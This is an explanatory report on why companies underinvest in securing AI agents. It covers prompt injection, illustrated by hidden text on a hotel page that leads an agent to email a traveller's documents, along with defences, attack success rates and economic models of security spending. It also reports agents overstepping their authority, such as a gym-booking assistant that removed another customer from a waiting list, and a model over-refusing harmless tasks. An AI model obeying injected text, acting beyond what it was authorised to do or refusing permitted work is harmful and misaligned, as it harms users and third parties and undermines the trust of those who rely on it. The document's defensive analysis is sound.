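# Commercial Pressure and Security Caution in the Release of AI Agents

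## AI agents, their weakness, and who is exposed to it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. A language model alone produces text, and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes the action itself. By 2025 several companies were selling agents to businesses and the general public, and some said openly that their products had a security weakness nobody knew how to remove. OpenAI, the maker of the ChatGPT chatbot, called defence against this weakness "a hard, open problem" in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), and in the same post advised customers on how to use agents that have it.

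How much such a company spends on protecting an agent, and how long it waits before release, depends in good part on who bears the damage when the agent fails. To work out who that is, one has to know what agents do and how they go wrong.

### One task, step by step

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, acknowledges this and offers a working description close to the one above. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, contrast agents with older automation such as trading bots, whose designers could list in advance nearly everything the bot might do. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because it works out its steps as it goes.

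Suppose a consultant is speaking at a conference in Lisbon. She tells her AI assistant that the invitation is in her inbox, and asks it to book a flight and a hotel for under 900 euros and tell the organisers when she will land. Software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and her request into one long text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a tool call ("search the mailbox for Lisbon"), the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the text and passes the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the trip is booked.

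| Step | Tool call | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dates and the venue | Search the mailbox, open the invitation | Reading all her mail, strangers' messages included |
| Check that she is free | Open the calendar | Her appointments, with other people's names in them |
| Compare flights and hotels | Browse the web | Pages that anyone may have written |
| Book | Fill in forms and pay | Her card, her passport details, perhaps her log-ins |
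| Tell the organisers | Send an email | Sending mail in her name |

Each permission covers more than its step requires. To find one invitation, the assistant has to search through bank statements and other people's letters too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, ties the level of risk directly to these permissions. Its example of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Such excess seems to be common. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary.

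The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. This gives the consultant limited protection, because the travel assistant's task requires three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes this combination as a "lethal trifecta".

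### Prompt injection

One of the hotel pages might contain a sentence, in white letters on a white background, that asks any software reading the page for the traveller's documents. The consultant would not see it, but the harness would paste it into the model's text along with the room prices, and the model might then call the email tool to send the documents. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text that the agent reads, such as a web page or email, as an instruction.

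David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why prompt injection works. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, in which someone types part of a command into a field on a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database engine cannot run the contents, whatever they are.

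The fix requires two separate channels, but a language model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the consultant's request and the hotel's page are all part of that sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

Models follow the right instructions most of the time because developers train them to. But training only makes this more likely, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts, but attackers that kept rewriting their injections, for about 250 tries, still broke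 up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks.

The researchers picked those 40 hard cases because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them, so the 10% does not predict the rate for a commercial product. Even the lower figure is a concern, because each email costs an attacker almost nothing. If a rate of half a percent carried over to real mailboxes, a message sent to 10,000 agents would hijack about 50.

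Nobody knows how to make a model reliably distinguish instructions from data, but engineers can limit what a fooled model can do. The Frontier Model Forum points to a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a web page cannot silently take over the commands. This protection relies on fixed rules outside the model, not on the model's judgement. The essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* argues that the techniques known in 2025 either severely restricted what an agent could be used for or only made attacks more laborious.

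David C advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and planning for the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

Outside critics expect the problem to last, and OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Half a year later, a researcher from OWASP, a software-security organisation, still called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

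It is much less clear how often criminals use the technique. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt it to any significant extent. By August 2026 they were building tools for it, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that Ox Security found prompt injection or tampered tools in 22% of the servers it had flagged as suspicious in one ecosystem of agent tools. That figure comes from a company that sells security, covers only servers already under suspicion, and doesn't measure how many attacks worked.

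### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, describes an AI assistant that made changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved either action.

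The agencies' joint guidance calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agent reaches the stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The travel assistant might similarly cancel a colleague's reservation in a shared company account to free a cheap seat.

In a prompt injection, somebody else's goal replaces the user's. Here the agent still pursues the user's goal, but by means she did not authorise, so a filter that catches malicious text does not help the gym customer. Narrow permissions help in both cases, as does pausing for approval before any step the agent cannot undo.

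### Who can act, and who pays

The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work in its own business or offers it to its customers; in the example, the consultant's employer. The *user* is the consultant. A *third party* is anyone harmed by an agent who has no contract with its developer or deployer. (The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase differently, for the shops and websites that agents visit.)

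Developers have the most control because they train the model and decide when the product is ready. A deployer cannot retrain someone else's model, but it can set permissions, keep logs and run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems.

Users can take precautions too. OpenAI's post advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, read its confirmation requests carefully, watch it while it works on a bank's site, and avoid broad instructions. This is sensible advice, but following it takes the attention that users bought the agent to save. The Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that people will click through confirmations, leaving only an illusion of oversight.

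Third parties can do almost nothing to protect themselves. Some of the messages in the consultant's mailbox come from people who have never heard of her assistant, and if it forwards the mailbox to a thief, the thief gets their secrets too. The owner of a website can at least tighten its checks on who changes what, an option the customer on the waiting list did not have.

So the harm can fall on people who have little power to prevent it. The consultant may lose money and her employer may lose client files, while the developer risks losing its reputation and some customers, and perhaps being sued. It is uncertain how much of the damage the developer will bear because, as Tang and Saadé observe, responsibility becomes diffuse when several companies have contributed to an agent. The programmer Simon Willison would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser, but only because the friend would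 face social consequences for abusing it. An AI system faces none, so threatening it is pointless, and any deterrent has to work on the people and companies behind it.

### Expected loss, externality and the meaning of "should"

Economists compare risks by their expected loss, the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) splits expected harm more finely, into the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation, or how far an error spreads before someone stops it. Where a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, an agent that makes the same mistake keeps placing bad orders until someone checks.

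An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people who did not make it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that operate their users' accounts, lists privacy leaks, fraud risk and security vulnerabilities among the externalities that such agents may impose on platforms and third parties.

A hypothetical example shows how an externality can affect a developer's decision. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 1 in 1,000 per user per year and the damage is 20,000 euros, of which 2,000 falls on the developer, 6,000 on the user and her employer, and 12,000 on third parties. The expected loss is 20 euros per user per year, and the developer's share is 2 euros. A safeguard that costs 5 euros per user per year and halves the probability would save 10 euros in total but only 1 euro for the developer, so a developer that looks only at its own losses won't build it.

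Even if customers understood the danger, the safeguard would save them and the developer a combined 4 euros, less than the 5 euros it costs. Better-informed buyers would help in many cases, but here most of the damage falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

The example also gives one standard for how much a company should invest in security. It should keep investing until another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected loss, counting everyone's losses. Investment here means everything given up to reduce the chance or size of harm: money, staff time, delayed release and removed features. By this standard, some risk is acceptable, and a company can be too careful, because people who would benefit from an agent lose something while they wait for it.

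*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same kind of social optimum as its benchmark. It builds on a 2003 result by the economists Kunreuther and Heal, who showed that when one party's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk, parties deciding separately invest too little in protection overall.

The standard's weakness is that it weighs users' convenience against losses to people who never agreed to the trade. A net benefit does not help the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. Someone who cares about consent will want compensation for third parties, or tighter limits than efficiency alone would justify. The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is closer to that view, though their argument is based on security rather than consent.

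*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that commercial pressure leads companies to secure agents less than they should. Companies collect the gains from unverified agents at once, while the costs fall on society or arrive later, so private incentives favour speed. In Choi's model, by contrast, a profit-seeking firm may deploy less of an agent as it improves, if breaches are expensive and a more capable agent needs wider access. But that firm pays for breaches out of its own profit. The two arguments are compatible, and which of them describes the market for agents depends largely on how much of the damage falls on the company that deploys the agent.

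## What protecting an agent costs in usefulness, labour and time

Safeguards differ in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness, how much human attention they require, how long they delay its release and how much risk they leave.

### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

If the consultant's travel assistant can email only the conference organisers, a hostile hotel page can no longer make it send her passport details to a stranger, and she loses nothing she needed for the trip. The Frontier Model Forum describes such limits and a stricter rule under which no agent may have all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. That rule would exclude the travel assistant. A logged-out mode is a compromise in which the agent compares flights without her credentials and she makes the booking herself.

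Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, but the agent can still misuse those permissions, for instance by paying for the wrong hotel. It also takes work, because somebody has to decide what each task needs, and a policy that fits the task poorly makes the agent less useful. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy. On three of four models, the agents' task success fell by 64–75%, with no clear drop in successful attacks. In *CapLite* (2026), a comparison of defences on small models, Progent preserved more usefulness than its rivals but let through 676 attacks. The two tests used different attacks and models, so neither shows how much usefulness is lost to least privilege in general.

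Permissions could also change during a task, so that the assistant has access to the mailbox for only one search. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its brief that this works poorly for recurring tasks. An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning needs the same access each time.

A sandbox limits the damage regardless of what the model does. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, with no network connection, can ruin the copy but cannot send it to anyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, offers a sandbox. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the sandbox takes work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. That may be acceptable for editing code, but a travel assistant is useless without network access.

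### Asking a person first

Approval prompts leave the agent's abilities intact but take up the user's time and effort. The harness shows her an action and waits for her approval before carrying it out. Claude Code originally did this for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Users approve 97% of the commands that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that people approve without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a command late in a long series.

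In an experiment that Anthropic also commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was about to replace the prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer guarding her own production database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

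Many users bypass some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Approval therefore seems most useful when it is rare. One confirmation before the travel assistant pays takes the consultant a few seconds, but thirty might take her longer than booking the trip herself.

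### Training and filters

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and add filters for the cases where training fails. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces approval prompts, has two filters. A probe scans tool output and attaches a warning if the text looks like an injection. A classifier then checks each risky action before it runs, and blocks it if the user did not authorise it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the hotel page, so text hidden on the page cannot reach it directly.

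Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, gives attack success rates with and without such filters. The figures below are the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on. The first two settings used probes as filters, and the browser setting used the full auto mode.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no filters | Opus 4.8, filters | Opus 5, no filters | Opus 5, filters |
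|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

Training made a large difference, since Opus 5 without filters did better than Opus 4.8 with them in the first two settings. But newer models aren't automatically more resistant. In the browser test without filters, attackers succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, two other recent Claude models.

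Comparing companies is difficult. On a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several developers and government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, published the comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 reported tests of only known attacks on a single type of connection to outside services.

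Filters cost usefulness when they stop harmless actions. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic measured both. The first, a quick check, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second look at whatever the first had flagged cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (That last figure rests on only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.)

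Cruder filters have a worse trade-off. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that ProtectAI, a detection filter, scored 93% for security and 41% for usefulness. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, scored 65% for security and 60% for usefulness. Filters also add computation. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two systems that run an extra model around every tool call roughly quadrupled the tokens used per task.

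Training can also make a model too cautious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

### Why a 1% success rate is weak protection

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low. Anthropic reported about that figure for its browser agent, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The reason is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened in the attempts before it, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

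$$P(n) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts against the same agent tend to fail for the same reason. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's tests of an older model, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

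The Opus 5 card contains a more extreme case. In the computer-use test without filters, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, about nine scenarios would have been breached at least once. The average therefore overstates the danger to most users and badly understates it for anyone whose agent works in conditions like those of the weak scenario.

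Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker or the defender. Attackers who learn from failure improve, and the attackers in these tests did learn. Outside the laboratory, attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, as Anthropic notes. But if an attacker sends one message to thousands of agents, the expected number of hijacked agents is the same whether or not the successes are independent.

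No attack succeeded in the browser test of Opus 5, which comprised 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. The result led The Decoder to publish an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.23% would produce no successes in a test of this size one time in 20, and at that rate at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about half the time. Resisting one set of attacks may also be weak evidence that a model will resist another. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attack on GPT-5.5 in 949 tries, yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

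### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a design that builds on an earlier idea of Simon Willison's and uses two models. For the Lisbon trip, the first model would read only the consultant's request and write a program to find the invitation, extract the dates, search for flights, pay, and email the organisers. The second model, which has no tools, would read the invitation and the hotel pages and could only return values such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the program and can check each value's origin against security rules before every tool call.

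A hidden sentence on the hotel page can still corrupt a value, so the assistant might book a bad hotel at a false price, but the sentence cannot add a step that emails the user's documents to a thief. The design does little to stop agents from exceeding their authority, because the first model may write unauthorised steps into the program itself.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on a standard benchmark in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they applied CaMeL to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. They measured the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack, using one set of industrial maintenance tasks and another of office, banking and travel tasks.

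| Model | Industrial, without CaMeL | Industrial, with CaMeL | Office and travel, without CaMeL | Office and travel, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

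Fable 5's low scores on the office tasks partly reflect its refusals. With refusals excluded, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4% when protection was added. The protection also cut the average attack success rate on these tasks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to the next disguised as trusted instructions, and an extended version of CaMeL stopped those too.

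Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. If the invitation turns out to require registration on another site first, and the plan has no step for that, the agent cannot add one. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences cannot support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. That is a serious limitation for a product whose appeal is that it works out its own steps.

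Stronger models lost less on the whole, so the loss may shrink as models improve. Some of the labour is also one-off, such as describing the format of every tool's output in advance. But on this evidence the trade-off looks poor for GPT-5.5, because no attack had succeeded against it even without CaMeL. A company that judged by this benchmark would give up 13 points of task success on the office tasks for no visible gain. It would get protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, but that is difficult to advertise.

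CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. In the *CapLite* comparison it used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found it roughly 10 to 100 times slower than an undefended agent, which took 11 to 14 seconds. The defence that *CapLite* proposes used 17,100 tokens per task and let no attacks through, but its agents completed only 29% of their tasks under attack. Three looser designs completed 35–41%, but each let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

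### Safeguards that make an agent easier to sell

A safeguard can benefit the company that builds it, because some customers won't use an agent without one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer whose colleagues hated approval prompts but whose company considered skipping them too great a security and legal risk. He had started building his own filter but dropped the project when auto mode came out. He now often runs three or four sessions in parallel, but goes back to approving steps himself when the work affects other teams.

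Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Auto mode could plausibly cause some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the customers who chose it may already have been keener users. A false alarm usually requires only one retry, and Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for the extra tokens. Auto mode is safer than switching the checks off and just as convenient, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who used to read every command carefully.

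Even this safeguard took time. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July and began making it the default on 14 August. Preparation for that last step included a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted attacks into coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Other tests did not delay a launch, and Opus 5 came out while the bug bounty in which outsiders attack the live model was still being set up.

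Auto mode sells because it saves buyers the hours they would otherwise spend approving commands. Users may also not notice a limit on outgoing email if their task never exceeds it. There is less incentive to adopt a design like CaMeL, because it makes the agent slower and less capable for its user, while part of the protection goes to other people whose emails are in the user's mailbox.

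## How much a profit-seeking company spends on security

A company that considers only its own profit still spends money on security, because breaches cost it money too. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information, such as its customer records. The same reasoning applies to AI agents and to any other product with weaknesses that spending can reduce.

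### The Gordon–Loeb model

The company chooses an amount *z* to minimise

$$S(z,v)\,L + z$$

Here *L* is what the company would lose in a breach, *v* is the chance of a breach if it spends nothing more, and *S(z, v)* is the chance after it spends *z*. The first term is the expected loss after that spending, and the second is the spending itself. For an agent, *z* includes any revenue the company gives up by launching later.

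Gordon and Loeb put a few conditions on *S*. Spending nothing leaves the risk at *v*, and a system with no weakness stays safe whatever the company spends. Each further dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the company likes, though never all the way. Under these conditions a company that spends anything at all should stop at the amount *z\** where

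$$-\frac{\partial S(z^*,v)}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar would prevent, counting only the company's own losses.

To get numbers, one has to choose a formula for *S*. A simple one, from a family that Gordon and Loeb studied, is

$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{\alpha z + 1}$$

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose a developer's agent has a 40% chance of a serious breach, so *v* = 0.4, and α is 0.00001 per dollar. The first 100,000 dollars then halve the risk to 20%. The next halving takes another 200,000 dollars, and the one after that 400,000. With this formula, the stopping rule becomes

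$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v L} - 1}{\alpha}$$

If a breach would cost the developer 10 million dollars, αvL is 40 and its square root is about 6.32. The developer spends about 532,000 dollars on security, which leaves a breach risk of 6.3%. Spending another 168,000 dollars would lower the risk to 5%, but it would prevent only 132,000 dollars of expected loss, so the developer does not spend it.

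These figures are invented, but the result does not depend on the company being careless or ignorant. A company that knows exactly how risky its product is, and cares only about money, still chooses to leave some of that risk in place.

### The 37% ceiling

If the developer spends nothing, its expected loss is *vL*, or 4 million dollars in the example. It would never pay more than that for security, because it would do better to accept the risk. Gordon and Loeb found a much lower ceiling for two families of formulas, one that includes the formula above and another in which *S* equals *v* raised to the power αz + 1:

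$$z^* \le \frac{vL}{e} \approx 0.37\,vL$$

The best amount to spend is at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The developer in the example spends about 13%.

Mathematicians later extended the ceiling to many other formulas, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a non-technical guide to the model. But the ceiling does not hold for every formula that meets the original conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which the best amount to spend comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he no longer required the second derivative of *S* to be continuous, the best amount came close to 100%.

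The ceiling depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In Willemson's extreme cases, they hardly diminish at all, and removing the threat completely costs slightly less than the expected loss, so a company should keep spending until the threat is gone.

In practice, nobody knows which formula describes a real product. Willemson sees no reason to think either of the original families of formulas matches a real case, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* concedes that there is "no absolute procedure" for estimating what extra spending will achieve. So 37% is a poor budget target, and even where that ceiling holds, the right amount to spend may be far below it.

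### A weakness that money barely reduces

Gordon and Loeb found that a profit-seeking company does not always spend the most on security where it is most vulnerable, which matters for prompt injection.

In the second family of formulas, with α and the 10-million-dollar loss as before, the company should spend about 3.1 million dollars if the chance of a breach starts at 95%, but nothing if it starts at 99%. This is because spending in this family barely reduces a very high starting risk. The first dollar prevents nearly five dollars of expected loss at 95% but slightly less than one dollar at 99%, and every later dollar prevents less still.

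A developer could therefore know that its agent is badly exposed, calculate correctly, and still do nothing to reduce the exposure. The developer could instead keep the agent away from the information, but the model leaves out that option because it covers only how much to spend on protecting information that a company has already exposed.

### When most of the loss falls on others

So far *L* has been the company's own loss. Suppose the breach would do 50 million dollars of damage, 10 million to the developer and 40 million to its customers and third parties. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds such external costs to the private ones.

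The developer's own calculation does not change, so it spends 532,000 dollars and leaves a 6.3% risk. If it had to bear the full loss of 50 million dollars, it would spend about 1.31 million and leave a 2.8% risk. The additional 782,000 dollars would prevent about 1.75 million dollars of expected loss, but four-fifths of that saving would go to other people.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the loss. Its last column adds the company's spending to everyone's remaining expected loss.

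| Loss the company bears (dollars) | Share of the total | Spending (dollars) | Breach risk left | Total expected cost to everyone (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.5% | 0 | 40% | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 1% | 41,000 | 28.3% | 14.2 million |
| 5 million | 10% | 347,000 | 8.9% | 4.8 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 532,000 | 6.3% | 3.7 million |
| 25 million | 50% | 900,000 | 4.0% | 2.9 million |
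| 50 million | 100% | 1,314,000 | 2.8% | 2.7 million |

A company that bears half the loss comes close to the best result, while one that bears 1% does very badly. In this formula, the remaining risk varies with the inverse square root of the loss the company bears, so the first increases in its share bring most of the improvement. If real products behave like this, a rule that makes companies pay for only some of the harm could still help a good deal.

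The table may be too favorable to the company because it assumes that every dollar of security lowers everyone's losses in the same proportion. Real companies choose among safeguards, and one that cares about its own 10 million will prefer those that protect its own systems and reputation. For example, limiting what an agent can send to strangers may protect them a lot but do little for the developer.

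### A price on unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu build a similar calculation for agents in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their company deploys agents and decides how much to spend on verification, meaning having people check what the agents did. For a given amount of agent work, it chooses a verification budget *B* to minimise

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,\bigl(1-s_v(B)\bigr)\,L_a$$

*C(B)* is the cost of the checking. *L*ₐ is the amount of work the agents do, and *s*ᵥ is the share of that work the company can afford to verify. Alignment, τ, is the degree to which the agents do what people intended, from 0 to 1. The "priced liability wedge", ℓ, is what the company actually pays for each unit of work that is both unchecked and misdirected. It includes legal claims, insurance requirements, disclosure rules and damage to the company's reputation.

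The expression has the same structure as Gordon and Loeb's, with the unverified share in place of the breach probability and ℓ(1 − τ)*L*ₐ in place of the loss. The company raises its budget until another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar of priced harm.

If ℓ is close to zero, the company saves almost nothing by spending on security, so its budget falls to the lowest feasible level however much damage the agents do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the central market failure of an economy that runs on agents. It also predicts that companies will keep hiring expert checkers in fields where failure is expensive for them, such as healthcare, finance and defence, and do without them where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

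Two other results are that a company should spend more on checking if it deploys more agents, because it has more at stake, and less if its agents are better aligned, because each unchecked action does less harm on average. Spending less is reasonable if the company knows how well aligned its agents are. But if it overestimates their alignment, it will cut back on checking when it needs to discover its mistake.

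Companies also have a reason to underinvest that the Gordon–Loeb model doesn't include. When one company works out how to check agents, it pays the whole cost, but the tools and knowledge help other companies too. So each has some reason to wait for the others.

These results come from what the paper describes as a sketch, and the full formal treatment is still to come. They also depend on ℓ, which the model does not estimate.

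### Competition among deployers

Most agents reach users through more than one company, and those companies have rivals. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer can add safety training of its own, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money, through penalties or lost reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

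$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

The term *a* is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, and *b* scales the accident costs that training can remove. The developer collects *n* examples for safety training, and deployer *i* collects *k*ᵢ. The developer's examples help every deployer but suit each one's task less well than the deployer's own examples, so the exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts them. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. Tsoy points out that the accident term has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's families.

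He finds that competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it sells more, and takes some of those sales from other agencies. The agency gains from the sales it takes, but they are only a transfer within the industry.

The size of the effect depends on the number of deployers and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five deployers and a similarity of 0.5, his formulas imply that for every dollar of profit a deployer gains by becoming safer, its four rivals together lose about 57 cents. A cartel would take this loss into account and invest less. If β is 1 and the deployers do their own training, the competitors' combined level of training, *k*ᵢ + *n*^ρ, is about 50% higher than the cartel's.

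Competition may still give the public too little safety. Maximum industry profit is a low benchmark, since a cartel would also ignore customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products. Tsoy's second benchmark, market welfare, counts those gains, and in the example with five deployers the competitors fall slightly short of it. They exceed it only if their products are more alike or there are more competitors. In his main results, market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

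But each new rival also takes sales from the existing deployers, and a deployer with fewer sales has less to gain from making each one safer. When deployers do their own safety training, adding a competitor therefore lowers how much each invests, though the amount stays above the cartel's level.

The result also depends on accidents being expensive for the deployer. If four-fifths of the damage fell on people who could neither sue nor take their business elsewhere, *b* would be a fifth as large. With the numbers above, the competing deployers would then invest about a third less than a cartel that had to pay for all the damage. Competition makes a company respond more strongly only to the losses it bears.

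### Why the developer may do too little

The developer in Tsoy's model bears no accident costs, but it can charge more for a safer AI model, so it has some reason to invest in safety. But it recovers only part of the investment's value because it splits the gains with each deployer when they negotiate the fee.

Suppose extra training would cost the developer 3 million dollars and save each of five deployers 1 million. The total saving of 5 million exceeds the cost, so the training should go ahead. But if the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it recovers only 2.5 million and turns the project down. If it charges for each use, it recovers even less, because the fee raises the deployers' running costs and they use the model less. For this reason, Tsoy finds that developers invest more under subscriptions.

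All five deployers would be better off if they paid for the training together. But each bargains separately, and only after the developer has decided how much to spend. None has a reason to pay for a benefit the other four would share.

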